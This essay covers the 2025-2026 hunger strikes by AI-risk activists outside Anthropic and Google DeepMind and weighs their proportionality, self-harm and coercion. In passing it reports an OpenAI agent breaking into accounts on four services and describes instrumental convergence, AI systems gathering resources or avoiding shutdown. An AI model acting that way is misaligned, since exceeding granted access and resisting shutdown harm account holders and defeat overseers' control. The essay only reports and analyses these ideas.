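# Hunger strikes outside AI labs and protest that burdens the protester

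## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A hunger strike is a protest in which someone publicly refuses food, usually while still taking water, to press a demand or draw attention to a wrong. In September 2025 a few people began hunger strikes against the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Guido Reichstadter sat outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Michaël Trazzi and then Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Samuel Shadrach fasted on a livestream from India. Elliot Callender began another strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 and was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

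A hunger strike is the clearest case of self-burdening protest, meaning protest whose main burden falls by design on the protester rather than on the target or the public. This matters because two of the usual tests for a protest concern harm. Proportionality requires that the harm an act does is not too great for the good one can expect from it. Necessity requires that no less harmful act would achieve as much. A blockade can fail either test because of what it does to commuters or office staff, whereas a man who goes hungry on a pavement seems to harm only himself. How far that holds depends on what he asked for and from whom, how long he meant to go on, and what happened to his health. The press has reported these details unevenly, sometimes giving the wrong day and in one case reversing the meaning of a remark.

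The strikers mostly fear AI that does not exist yet. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay based on an interview, Trazzi (2025) grants that the models of that time could not directly cause a catastrophe. He sees the danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. Each generation would be better at building the next, people would lose the ability to check the work, and the result might be an uncontrolled system far better than any human at engineering viruses or other weapons. He thought AI would more likely than not reach that stage before 2030. Shadrach describes a similar loss of control over an AI that can make long plans and carry them out, and also worries that the few people who did control such a system would rule everyone else. The strikers also point to a 2023 statement that called the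 risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which both Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, signed. Others dispute the danger, or at least how near it is. When Anthropic warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself, Scientific American ran the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

### Reichstadter outside Anthropic, September 2025

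Reichstadter, then 45, says his last meal before the strike was chicken and pasta on 31 August 2025. The next day he put up a folding chair and an A-frame sign outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He took water, electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. According to Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, he used to own a jewellery business in Florida, and he put a twenty-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI.

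He had also gone on hunger strike in April 2022, to pressure the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. That fast lasted 14 days according to The SF Standard and 15 according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025). He also founded Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at everything) and that had blocked the doors of OpenAI before his strike at Anthropic. After the first week at Anthropic, he told Business Insider that he was "feeling good".

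On the first day, Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei. Business Insider reported that he delivered it to Amodei's desk, while The SF Standard reported that he gave it to a security guard in the lobby. The letter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the race among AI companies. On the ninth day, Reichstadter told Wilkins, of the website Futurism, that the companies were "consciously endangering" him and his family. About two weeks after delivering the letter, he told The SF Standard that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives.

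A striker's end condition is whatever he says would end the strike, such as a concession, a date or a medical limit. Reichstadter's was much smaller than his demands. He told Business Insider that he would wait outside the office for Amodei's answer, and The SF Standard that he would go on indefinitely until Amodei agreed to meet him. On his own terms, Anthropic could have ended the fast with a conversation, without pausing any training runs. This is easy to miss because the sign and the online posts were all about stopping the race.

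He announced no last day, so his strike was open-ended, meaning it would continue until someone met a demand or he stopped. Open-ended strikes, unlike those with a set end date, carry at least a suggestion that the striker could die. It is hard to say how strong that suggestion was here. "Indefinitely" sounds as if he was prepared to die, but in the same interview he said he was there to get the word out for as long as he could, which sounds more as if he expected to stop when his body could no longer continue.

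One supporter argued online that choosing Anthropic made sense because it presents itself as the more careful company. Many of its employees care about safety, the supporter reasoned, so a starving man at the entrance would start arguments inside the building, and Amodei has spoken so often about the risks of AI that he would look inconsistent if he ignored the striker. Reichstadter seems to have had the staff in mind as well as the chief executive. On a video call with Sheremet, he retold the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and said he wanted to see whether there were "10 people of integrity at Anthropic".

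Two weeks in, the company had not publicly responded to the protest and had not immediately answered Business Insider's request for comment. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026). His last meal was on 31 August, so the strike ended around 30 September.

### Trazzi and Sheremet outside DeepMind, September 2025

Trazzi began on Friday 5 September and said he was there in support of Reichstadter. He was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud in France. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked as a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He then turned to making podcasts, short videos and a documentary about AI policy. He knew how to get media coverage, and he got a good deal of it within days.

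Trazzi demanded a conditional pause pledge, a company's public promise to stop developing more powerful models if all its main rivals do the same. His wording shifted between development and release. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces the statement he posted on the first day, in which he called on Hassabis to promise in public that DeepMind would stop developing frontier AI models, provided that every other major AI company agreed to stop too. (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.) In both of his Business Insider pieces, he instead asked Hassabis to promise not to *release* another frontier model if the others held back too. An open letter published a few days into the strike again referred to development, and specified that the other companies included those in China.

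Trazzi probably wanted a pledge about development rather than releases. A promise about releases would let a company keep training stronger models in private, where an AI that automates AI research would do its work, so it fits poorly with what he says he fears. The statement and the letter are also his own written words, while the version about releases comes from interviews that an outlet edited.

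Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that he looked for a demand that would make the world better and that Hassabis might actually agree to "in the next couple of weeks". The pledge would not have required DeepMind to stop anything immediately, which Trazzi said "a lot of people have misinterpreted". He hoped that if enough chief executives said the same thing in public, their statements would form a basis for an international agreement.

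Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined on the third day. He had left a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis, because he had come to think that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, rather than a technical one. He had also co-founded a group named Together Against AI. He and Trazzi made the same demand of Hassabis in nearly the same words, but Sheremet also said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. That makes his protest close to a time-limited strike, whose length the striker announces in advance so that there is no threat of death.

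On the fourth day Trazzi told Waite that he was hungry and that climbing stairs tired him. On Thursday 11 September, his seventh day, he announced that he was stopping. He had fainted, and two doctors had recommended that he end the fast. Sheremet carried on alone in London, with Reichstadter coaching him on nutrition over FaceTime. He finished on 23 September after 16 days, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. That was within the range he had set himself.

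Sheremet joined Trazzi's protest on about 7 September. Waite, who interviewed both men there, reports that Sheremet arrived on Trazzi's third day, which was 7 September, and counting back 16 days from 23 September gives the same date. The SF Standard, which spoke to Sheremet that weekend, reported that he and Trazzi had started together only six days earlier, which also gives a date of about 7 September. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* says that Sheremet led the protest from 5 September and Trazzi joined briefly, but this reverses their roles. Pulse also gives Sheremet's age as 25, which is less certain because the article mixes up the two men.

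DeepMind did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the open letter and that Hassabis had presumably read it. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, but Waite saw many more walk past with their eyes on the floor. Trazzi later released a 22-minute documentary, and in the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he mentions support from DeepMind employees. He became an organiser of a group named Stop the AI Race rather than fasting again outside Anthropic, and Futurism reported nearly 200 people at the group's demonstration there in 2026.

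### Shadrach in India, September 2025

Unlike the other strikers of 2025, Samuel Shadrach, 24, of Bengaluru, did not sit outside an office. He said he would be willing to if someone could solve his visa problem and find the funding, which he put at $20,000. He streamed his fast on YouTube and lived on water, electrolytes and magnesium supplements. He had graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 2023. ThePrint also calls him a graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, but it describes only a course, the ML Safety Scholars Program under the researcher Dan Hendrycks.

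He wanted a legally binding treaty, above all between the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. No company can sign such a treaty. He was open about using the fast to get attention for his argument and his own channel. In the early days, though, viewers commented more on his health than on AI, and one told him that the strike was not working and that continuing would be irrational.

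ThePrint put Shadrach on day 13 of his fast and Reichstadter on day 23. If both counts come from the same day, Shadrach started on about 11 September. He had committed to at least 18 days, until about 28 September, but had set no end date and named no concession that would end the fast sooner. He had also written that he would not fast to death, and would consider doing so only if he thought superintelligence more likely than not to arrive within a year. He was still fasting when ThePrint's article appeared, and had posted that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking" him.

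### Callender outside Anthropic, November 2026

By 2026, Stop AI member Kaufmyn and her co-organisers were shifting their attention from AI executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall, she said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Callender's hunger strike that November nonetheless took place outside a company again.

Callender's strike came out of a tense few weeks around Anthropic. In June the company had said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at choosing which experiments were worth running. Davis reports that in a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. AI researchers and local people demonstrated at the company's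 headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*), and Callender began the strike four days later.

He is 22 and had protested against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. His slogan asks Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. Behind the slogan stands a list of eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) goes through them:

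- Anthropic adds a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" to all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
- A treaty that halts further AI research, development and training is ratified.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
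- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, for instance on ways to improve human cognition.
- Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health falls below thresholds that he has set for himself.

Callender wants the text under the warning's heading to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Callender also wants it to tell users how long researchers have been discussing the risk of extinction, and to point them to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warning is the only condition that Anthropic could meet alone and without giving up its business. TechSpot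 remarks that the company's prospectus already contained a similar warning to investors.

Others joined Callender for shorter periods. A second protester, Sky Parker, planned a four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, Callender's fourth day, several people sat with him around a table set with empty plates. He has also asked Californians to call the governor's office and push for a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

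Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. Callender says he has talked to several employees and found them sympathetic, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news item *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026; roughly, "Activist fasts for a third day at Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks"). Nobody at the company has publicly confirmed his account.

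Callender's own posts are a better guide to the length of this strike than some of the news coverage. His daily posts start on 23 November, which makes 27 November day five, as Davis has it. Several outlets put him on his third day on the 27th, and InternetUA still did on the 28th, because they were repeating an update that was a few days old. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, written for the local news site Mission Local on 2 December, Pho (2026) counted that day as the tenth, which matches the posts. The strike was still going then.

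InternetUA's Ukrainian report changes the meaning of Callender's remarks, which is a worse mistake than getting dates wrong. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days to pressure them, which is a remark about leverage. InternetUA reports that he does not want to go past 40 days because he would like to spare the company the bad publicity. It also reports that he will move on to OpenAI if Anthropic refuses, whereas TechSpot reports that he will take the demand to OpenAI once Anthropic has agreed. The Ukrainian version would give readers the impression of a considerate protester who moves on when told no, and would mislead them about whether and how the strike puts pressure on Anthropic.

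The four strikes of 2025 and Callender's compare as follows.

| Striker and place | Dates | Demand | End condition | How it ended | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September to about 30 September 2025 | Stop developing frontier AI; work to halt the global race; Amodei to justify the risk | An answer from Amodei, later a meeting with him | He stopped after 30 days | No public reply in the first two weeks |
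| Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September 2025 | Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind will halt frontier development if all other major companies agree | No fixed last day | He fainted, and stopped on the advice of two doctors | No immediate comment to the press; a colleague passed his letter to Hassabis, by Trazzi's account |
| Denys Sheremet, outside Google DeepMind, London | About 7 to 23 September 2025 | The same as Trazzi's | One to three weeks, unless Google acted | He stopped after 16 days | As for Trazzi |
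| Samuel Shadrach, livestream from India | From about 11 September 2025, for at least 18 days planned | A binding treaty, above all between the US and China, to halt superintelligence | No concession or last day named; he ruled out fasting to death | Still fasting in ThePrint's report | He addressed governments, not one company |
| Elliot Callender, outside Anthropic, San Francisco | From 23 November 2026 | Stop recursive self-improvement; failing that, warn users that AI might kill everyone | Any one of eight, including the warning and a health limit | Still going on 2 December 2026 | No immediate comment to the press |

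### Why "the hunger strikes" are not one act

Whether the hunger strikes were justified has to be asked of each one separately, because the strikers made different demands. They know one another's work, and most of them took the idea from Reichstadter, directly or through someone else. But Trazzi asked for a halt only if other companies paused too, while Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop unconditionally and to press the other companies to stop too. An otherwise careful SF Standard article attributed Trazzi's condition to both men. Business Insider's summary left the condition out and said that both simply demanded that AI companies halt development.

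A common objection to the hunger strikes is that a company that stops on its own only lets less careful rivals take the lead, so it is unreasonable to starve oneself for that. This is a serious objection to Reichstadter's first demand, although his second, about international negotiations, partly answers it. It does not apply to Trazzi and Sheremet, because the pledge they want would bind DeepMind only once everyone else had agreed. They face a nearly opposite objection, that a promise so unlikely to take effect is worth little.

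The complaint that the target cannot deliver what the striker wants does not apply to any of these three strikes. Callender asked for a warning that Anthropic could write and publish by itself, and Reichstadter asked for a meeting that would have taken Amodei an hour. Shadrach wanted a treaty between the United States and China, which an AI company could not deliver, but he was addressing the public and governments.

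Callender would end his strike if any one of his conditions were met, and the easiest for Anthropic is to publish the warning, which is a page of text. A critic can miss this by picking out the condition about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and calling the whole protest absurd. The new theory of agents, the collapse of infrastructure and the health limit are not demands on Anthropic but circumstances in which he would think it pointless or too dangerous to continue. A defender can also go wrong by talking as if the warning were all that Callender wants. He would settle for it, but he wants Anthropic to stop building AI that improves itself, and if it did publish the warning he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

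The strikers also differed in how much danger they said they would face, and the length of a fast is a poor guide to its danger. Shadrach promised at least 18 days and ruled out death from the start. Sheremet named a range of one to three weeks and kept to it. Callender talks of 40 days or more, the longest figure any of the five has mentioned. He has a medical limit, but its strictness depends on thresholds he chose himself. Reichstadter said "indefinitely". Trazzi's fast was the shortest, yet he is the only one known to have fainted. A claim that the strikers were threatening to die therefore needs to identify which striker it means and which of his words support it.

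Trazzi went to London because of Reichstadter, and Sheremet went because of Trazzi, so an account of the harm and results of Reichstadter's fast should include the other two fasts and the day Trazzi fainted. But each man had his own demand and end condition, and took on his own risk.

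## Whether harm to oneself counts in judging proportionality

Reichstadter chose to go without food for 30 days, and he did not make anyone at Anthropic go hungry. Whether his protest was proportionate depends a good deal on whether his own hunger counts against it. If it does, a long fast is one of the more harmful protests a person can carry out alone; otherwise, it is milder than a march that closes a road for an afternoon.

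Philosophers have worked out proportionality mostly for self-defence, punishment and war, in which people harm others, and have written much less about protesters who harm themselves. *On a knife's edge* (Greenwood-Reeves, 2024) finds the same gap in legal writing. It explains that under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police and other public authorities must protect peaceful protest, but not protest that uses or threatens unlawful force against other people or their property. Because this rule considers only harm to others, a man who starves himself on a pavement is not a violent protester, however ill he becomes, though his fast may still do too much harm for the good he can expect from it.

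### Narrow and wide proportionality

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan draws distinctions about harming people in self-defence and war that carry over fairly well to hunger strikes. In *Proportionate Defense*, he distinguishes proportionality, which compares an act with doing nothing about the threat, from necessity, which compares it with other ways of reaching the same goal. Suppose the only way to stop someone from viciously pinching you is to kill him. Killing him is necessary, because nothing else would work, but it is disproportionate, so you have to put up with the pinch.

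Comparing a hunger strike with a blockade helps judge whether the strike is necessary, not whether it is proportionate. People who defend hunger strikes often confuse the two, calling a strike proportionate because it is gentler than a blockade. A strike could be much gentler and still be disproportionate because it does more harm than good.

There are two kinds of proportionality, depending on whether the person harmed has kept his right against the harm. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, names three ways to lose or give up that right. The person may deserve the harm, he may have consented to it, or he may be liable to it, meaning that he is responsible for a threat to someone else and it is fairer for him to suffer than for the victim. Narrow proportionality covers these three cases, and harm fails the test when it exceeds what the person deserves, has consented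 to or is liable to.

Wide proportionality covers harm to everyone else. The usual justification for harming people who have done nothing and agreed to nothing is that it is the lesser evil. To meet that standard, you have to prevent substantially more harm than you cause.

Consent changes which test applies to the striker's hunger. If he freely and rationally agrees to suffer harm for a good aim, he waives his right not to be harmed, to the extent of his agreement. Harm within those limits does not wrong him, so it does not have to be the lesser evil to be justified, as starving a stranger for the same cause would.

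A hunger striker harms himself, so he is unlikely to exceed his own consent on purpose, but he can do so by accident. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) lists kidney failure and Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, among the possible lasting effects. A striker who has agreed to feel weak and hungry but has never heard of these conditions has not clearly agreed to them. This is one reason the end conditions matter. Callender's health thresholds and Shadrach's refusal to fast to death are partly statements of how much harm each man has accepted. Reichstadter's "indefinitely" is much harder to read as such a statement.

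McMahan also thinks the two kinds of failure differ in seriousness. An act that harms someone more than he has agreed to may still be permissible, because the extra harm might be the lesser evil, but an act that harms innocent people more than a lesser-evil justification allows is always wrong. For a hunger strike, this means the more serious objections concern harm to people other than the striker.

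### Three views of the striker's own suffering

On the simplest view, the striker's suffering doesn't count in judging proportionality because he consents to it. Adults may fast for religious reasons, to lose weight or for no reason at all, and few people think they must first show that the benefits outweigh the discomfort. A mountaineer who loses a toe to frostbite has not wronged anyone, even if the climb wasn't worth the injury. Someone who fasts to warn people about AI seems to have at least as good a reason for accepting harm to himself.

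The trouble with this view is that strikers who consent to harm are still harmed, even if they have no complaint. If 1,000 people willingly starved themselves to the edge of death to get a company to reword a press release, none of them could complain, but it would still seem a terrible amount of suffering for a press release. McMahan discusses a similar problem with soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. Each may be liable to be killed, but he thinks the Falklands War would have been clearly disproportionate if Britain had needed to kill 100,000 Argentine soldiers to win it. He calls this proportionality in the aggregate. His argument concerns liability, not consent, but if the deaths of liable people can be disproportionate in total, it is hard to see why the suffering of willing people could not be.

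On a second view, the striker's suffering counts, but less than the same suffering in someone else. This view rests on what the philosopher Michael Slote called the self-other asymmetry. Suppose you can give up something worth 10 to you so that a stranger gets something worth 6. Most people would say that you may, and some would admire you for it, even though the total falls by 4. But taking the 10 from a third person to give the stranger 6 would be wrong.

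Slote and another philosopher, Michael Stocker, both argued that consent does not explain the asymmetry, even though you agree to your own sacrifice and the third person has not agreed to hers. On a common reading, you should not sacrifice one person's greater good for another's smaller gain, even if the first person permits it. This matters for hunger strikes because strikers have helpers. Reichstadter may be free to treat his own hunger lightly, but a supporter who urges him to go on for another week is dealing with somebody else's hunger, and can appeal to his consent but not to the asymmetry.

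People may also put themselves first. *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* gives the example of a person who could save a stranger's life only by losing both arms. He may refuse, even though the stranger would lose far more than he would, but he may not save one stranger's arms when he could save another stranger's life. Together, the two permissions suggest that each person has some freedom to decide how much his own interests count against other people's. So AI researchers who share the strikers' fears do nothing wrong by continuing to eat, and a hunger strike is not wrong merely because it harms the striker more than it benefits others.

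That freedom probably has limits. Someone can reasonably skip lunch for a trivial benefit to others, but if he ruins his health for it, he seems to treat himself as if he did not matter. So the asymmetry is a reason to give the striker's suffering a low weight rather than none, and it deals with the case of the 1,000 strikers and the press release better than consent does.

On a third view, the protester's suffering counts in full. The most direct argument for this comes from utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's total wellbeing. Hunger hurts a volunteer about as much as it hurts anyone else, so a fast that causes more misery than it prevents makes the world worse. The same reasoning implies that it is wrong to give up 10 units of your own wellbeing so that a stranger can gain 6, which few people believe. Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, accepts that the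 asymmetry between harming oneself and harming others is real and that traditional forms of utilitarianism are inconsistent with it, but denies that this is a deep fault in the spirit of the theory.

One way to repair utilitarianism is to say that an act is wrong only if some alternative would be better both for everyone in total and for everyone other than the agent. Giving up 10 so that a stranger gains 6 is then permissible, because keeping the 10 would be better in total but worse for the stranger. A hunger strike would be permissible if it did other people more good than harm and no alternative was better both in total and for others. In practice, this repair comes close to ignoring the striker's suffering, so a critic who wants to count it in full has to defend unrepaired utilitarianism, which is stricter and less popular.

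Followers of Immanuel Kant have a different reason for taking self-harm seriously. Kant held that we have duties to ourselves, because we must never treat a person merely as a means, and each of us is a person too. Many modern philosophers find such duties puzzling because you can release me from a debt I owe you, so I can presumably release myself from a duty I owe myself, and it is hard to see how such a duty binds me. Kantians answer that I owe the duty to the humanity in me and have no power to waive it. If they are right, the argument from consent fails because it assumes that the striker can give up his right.

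Even so, a hunger strike does not necessarily break a Kantian duty. Kant condemned suicide, but he left open whether someone who goes to certain death to save his country, or dies as a martyr for the good of humanity, is guilty of it. A fast of one to three weeks, like Sheremet's, is far from either. A Kantian would object more strongly to a man who planned to die outside an office because his death would make the news. That objection would not weaken as the expected benefits grew, so it is a limit on what he may do to himself rather than a consideration to weigh against those benefits.

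Of the three views, the asymmetry view fits best with how people judge sacrifice elsewhere.

### The argument over risking one's own life

The hunger strikes of September 2025 set off an online argument about whether anyone should risk their life for this cause. The writer who started it admired the strikers' courage but thought the strikes would not work and asked the strikers to stop. One commenter replied that it would be worth dying to reduce the risk of human extinction by even a fairly small percentage. The commenter argued that morality forbids us to gamble with other people's lives without asking them, but that this rule mostly does not apply when the life is our own. Medical ethics has a similar exception, with separate guidelines for researchers who experiment on themselves.

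Another commenter wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's own life. The commenter argued that nobody should trust their own calculation that their death would be worth it, because so many people have martyred themselves uselessly. The commenter also feared that suicidal people would talk themselves into dying for the cause when they needed help.

The comparison with medicine only partly supports the permissive rule. A researcher who tests a drug on herself wants as little danger as possible, whereas a hunger striker has a reason to let the danger grow, because it helps draw attention to him. The rule also covers only the striker's own claim to safety, but his death would harm other people too.

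History gives the stricter rule some support. In 1963 the monk Thich Quang Duc burned himself to death in Saigon over the government's treatment of Buddhists, and the photographs helped turn the United States against that government, which fell within months. The sociologist Michael Biggs identified more than 500 protest self-immolations in the four decades that followed, including over 200 in India against a plan to reserve university places for lower castes. Few people would say that most of these deaths were worth it. But a person who is fasting can usually change his mind the next morning, unlike someone who sets himself on fire. This history is therefore a good reason not to fast to death, which none of the five AI strikers said he would do, but a weak reason not to fast for two weeks with a doctor's advice.

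The two commenters disagreed less than it first seems. The first also thought that these particular strikes were unwise, and that dying without achieving any major change would have been a foolish choice. The second claimed only that a striker is likely to overestimate what his death would achieve, not that he undervalues his life. That is a reason to be more sceptical about the expected good, whatever weight one gives to the harm.

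### Who else bears the cost

A fast outside an office also burdens people other than the striker. They have not consented, or not to the same extent as he has, so wide proportionality applies to most of them. Some can complain that he wrongs them, while others merely suffer because of him.

A hunger striker's parents, partner and children may spend weeks afraid that he will collapse. McMahan discusses the parents of a man whom the state executes. Their terrible suffering counts in deciding whether the execution is proportionate, but they may have no right against that kind of harm, so it counts for less than a violation of their rights would. A striker's parents are in much the same position, but his young children could complain if he made himself unable to give them the care he owes them.

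Paramedics cannot reasonably object to treating a hunger striker who faints, since that is their job. A patient elsewhere who waits longer for an ambulance has a better complaint. Trazzi said during his strike that medics near the site were willing to help quickly if something went wrong, which would reduce the burden on other patients but not remove it.

Haselwarter and colleagues discuss two large hunger strikes that were hard on the people who provided care. In Belgium, 45 undocumented migrants in an occupied building lived on sweetened drinks for 64 days while volunteers monitored them. In a German city, about 50 asylum seekers on a public square gave up water as well as food. Some lost consciousness or went into shock. After they had gone four days without water, the police cleared the camp, and emergency crews used coercive measures against the strikers. Nobody died in either strike,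 but many of the health workers found the experience "extremely stressful or even traumatic". They could complain that the strikers had put them in an impossible position, though the volunteers had weaker grounds for this complaint than the crews on duty. The German crews could also blame the authorities.

One man fasting with water bears a much smaller burden than 50 people fasting without it. But even a limited fast can put people in hospital. The Nation (2025) reported on a fast over Gaza by members of Veterans for Peace, who distinguished it from an indefinite hunger strike. After ten days, a 72-year-old was told to stop or risk organ failure. After three weeks, a 74-year-old went into hospital with potassium levels that he was told were not compatible with life. The AI strikers were far younger, so their risk was probably lower.

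A security guard at the door may have to watch the striker weaken, decide when to call for help, and deal with him if he blocks the entrance. The guard has no say in whether the company trains a new model, and he could fairly complain if the striker made his own survival the guard's responsibility.

If employees who hurried past the strikers outside DeepMind felt awkward because someone was criticising their work, they have little to complain of, since nobody has a right to avoid criticism on a public street. Fear that a man might die at the entrance is a more serious burden. How much this burden counts also depends on whether the strikers are right about AI. If they are, executives who choose to build dangerous systems may be liable to some discomfort, but a cleaner or a receptionist is not. Whether the fast puts improper pressure on the company's decision is a separate question about coercion.

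### A worked comparison

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much depends on the weight of the striker's suffering. Let G be the good one can expect from a protest, S the harm to the protester and T the harm to everyone else. The protest passes if

G ≥ w × S + T

where w is the weight of the protester's own harm. Setting w at 0 ignores it, as the consent view does. Setting it at 1 counts it in full, as a utilitarian would. The asymmetry view falls somewhere between, and 0.5 will stand for it here.

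This example compares one person's 30-day fast with a three-hour blockade of an office door that affects 400 people. Protesters have used both tactics. TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* reports that Reichstadter had been arrested for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices before he fasted outside Anthropic. All the numbers below are invented. One point is roughly the harm of one person losing an hour to a moderate nuisance, and a death counts as 200,000 points.

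Suppose each day of the fast harms the striker by 20 points, for a total of 600. A 1% chance of a lasting injury worth 20,000 points adds 200, so S is 800. For everyone else, suppose the harm is 90 points for the worry of three relatives, 20 for clinicians, 20 for the chance of an ambulance call, 10 for security staff and 40 for employees, so T is 180.

In the blockade, 400 people lose three hours each, which counts for 1,200 points. Police and security work adds 100, so T is 1,300. The protester faces arrest and a court case, which count for 100 points in S.

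| | 30-day fast | Three-hour blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the protester (S) | 800 | 100 |
| Harm to others (T) | 180 | 1,300 |
| Good needed if w = 0 | 180 | 1,300 |
| Good needed if w = 0.5 | 580 | 1,350 |
| Good needed if w = 1 | 980 | 1,400 |

If each protest is expected to do 500 points of good, the blockade fails at every weight, and the fast passes only if the striker's own suffering counts for little or nothing. If the expected good is only 150 points, the fast fails even at w = 0, because relatives, clinicians and others bear 180 points of harm. Ignoring the striker's suffering therefore makes the fast much easier to justify, but the expected good must still outweigh the harm to others.

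If the chance of lasting injury rises from 1% to 4%, S becomes 1,400. The fast then needs 1,580 points of good at w = 1, which is more than the blockade needs, but only 880 at w = 0.5, which is less. People who agree about every fact could therefore still disagree about which protest is worse.

The formula sets a lower bar for the blockade than McMahan would. He requires the good to be substantially greater than the harm to innocent people, so T should probably count for more than its face value. If it counts double, the fast needs 360 points at w = 0 and the blockade needs 2,600. He also thinks it matters whether harm is a means or a side effect. A blockade works by taking people's time, whereas a striker's relatives are frightened as a side effect. In the blockade's favor, he thinks it matters whether a harm falls on one person or is spread over many, and three hours each from 400 people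 is easier to accept than 1,200 hours from one.

The fast must also be necessary. For McMahan, harm to the person who acts is one consideration in choosing between means, so the striker's hunger matters here even if consent removed it from proportionality. Suppose the same man could sit outside the office for 30 days with a sign and eat normally, which would do 100 points of harm to him and 60 to others. If that would do as much good as the fast, the fast is unnecessary at every weight, because even at w = 0 it does 180 points of harm to others instead of 60.

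If sitting there with a sign would do half as much good as the fast, 250 points instead of 500, which protest is better depends on w. At w = 0, the fast does 320 points more good than harm and the sign does 190, so the fast is better. At w = 0.5, the sign is better, because it still does 140 points more good than harm, while the fast does 80 points more harm than good.

The strikers could object that 500 points is far too low, because they are trying to prevent human extinction. Suppose a protest lowers the chance that 8 billion people die by one in ten billion. That is worth 0.8 lives, or 160,000 points, which is enough to justify the fast, whatever weight harm to oneself is given, and about 120 blockades as well. If we accept such a figure, proportionality rules out very few protests, even among those far more harmful than a fast. Whether a protest is justified then depends on whether it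 has even that small an effect, whether it might set the cause back, and whether something less harmful would work as well.

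## Whether a hunger strike coerces the company

A fast that harms hardly anyone but the striker may still be wrong if it works by coercing someone. Governments often make this complaint about hunger strikes in prisons and detention centres. *The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas 2023) quotes an Israeli minister who called a fast by 1,200 Palestinian prisoners "extortion" and an Australian minister who called an asylum seeker's fast "emotional blackmail". If the AI strikers are doing the same thing to Anthropic and DeepMind, they can't defend it by saying that they are the ones who suffer, because the complaint is about their method.

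### What makes a threat coercive

The philosopher Robert Nozick built his 1969 essay "Coercion" around the difference between threats and offers. A robber who wants your money or your life makes a threat, and a baker who wants two pounds for a loaf makes an offer. Refusing the robber leaves you worse off than if you had never met him, while refusing the baker does not. Telling a threat from an offer therefore requires a baseline, which is an idea of how things would have gone for you without the proposal. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events.

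"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a man who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the slave gains by accepting, but a threat compared with the life without beatings that the slave is entitled to. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat. Philosophers still disagree about which baseline to use. If only entitlements matter, it is hard to explain why a prisoner who deserves his sentence still seems coerced into staying in his cell, and if only the normal course of events matters, the slave owner's proposal counts as a generous offer.

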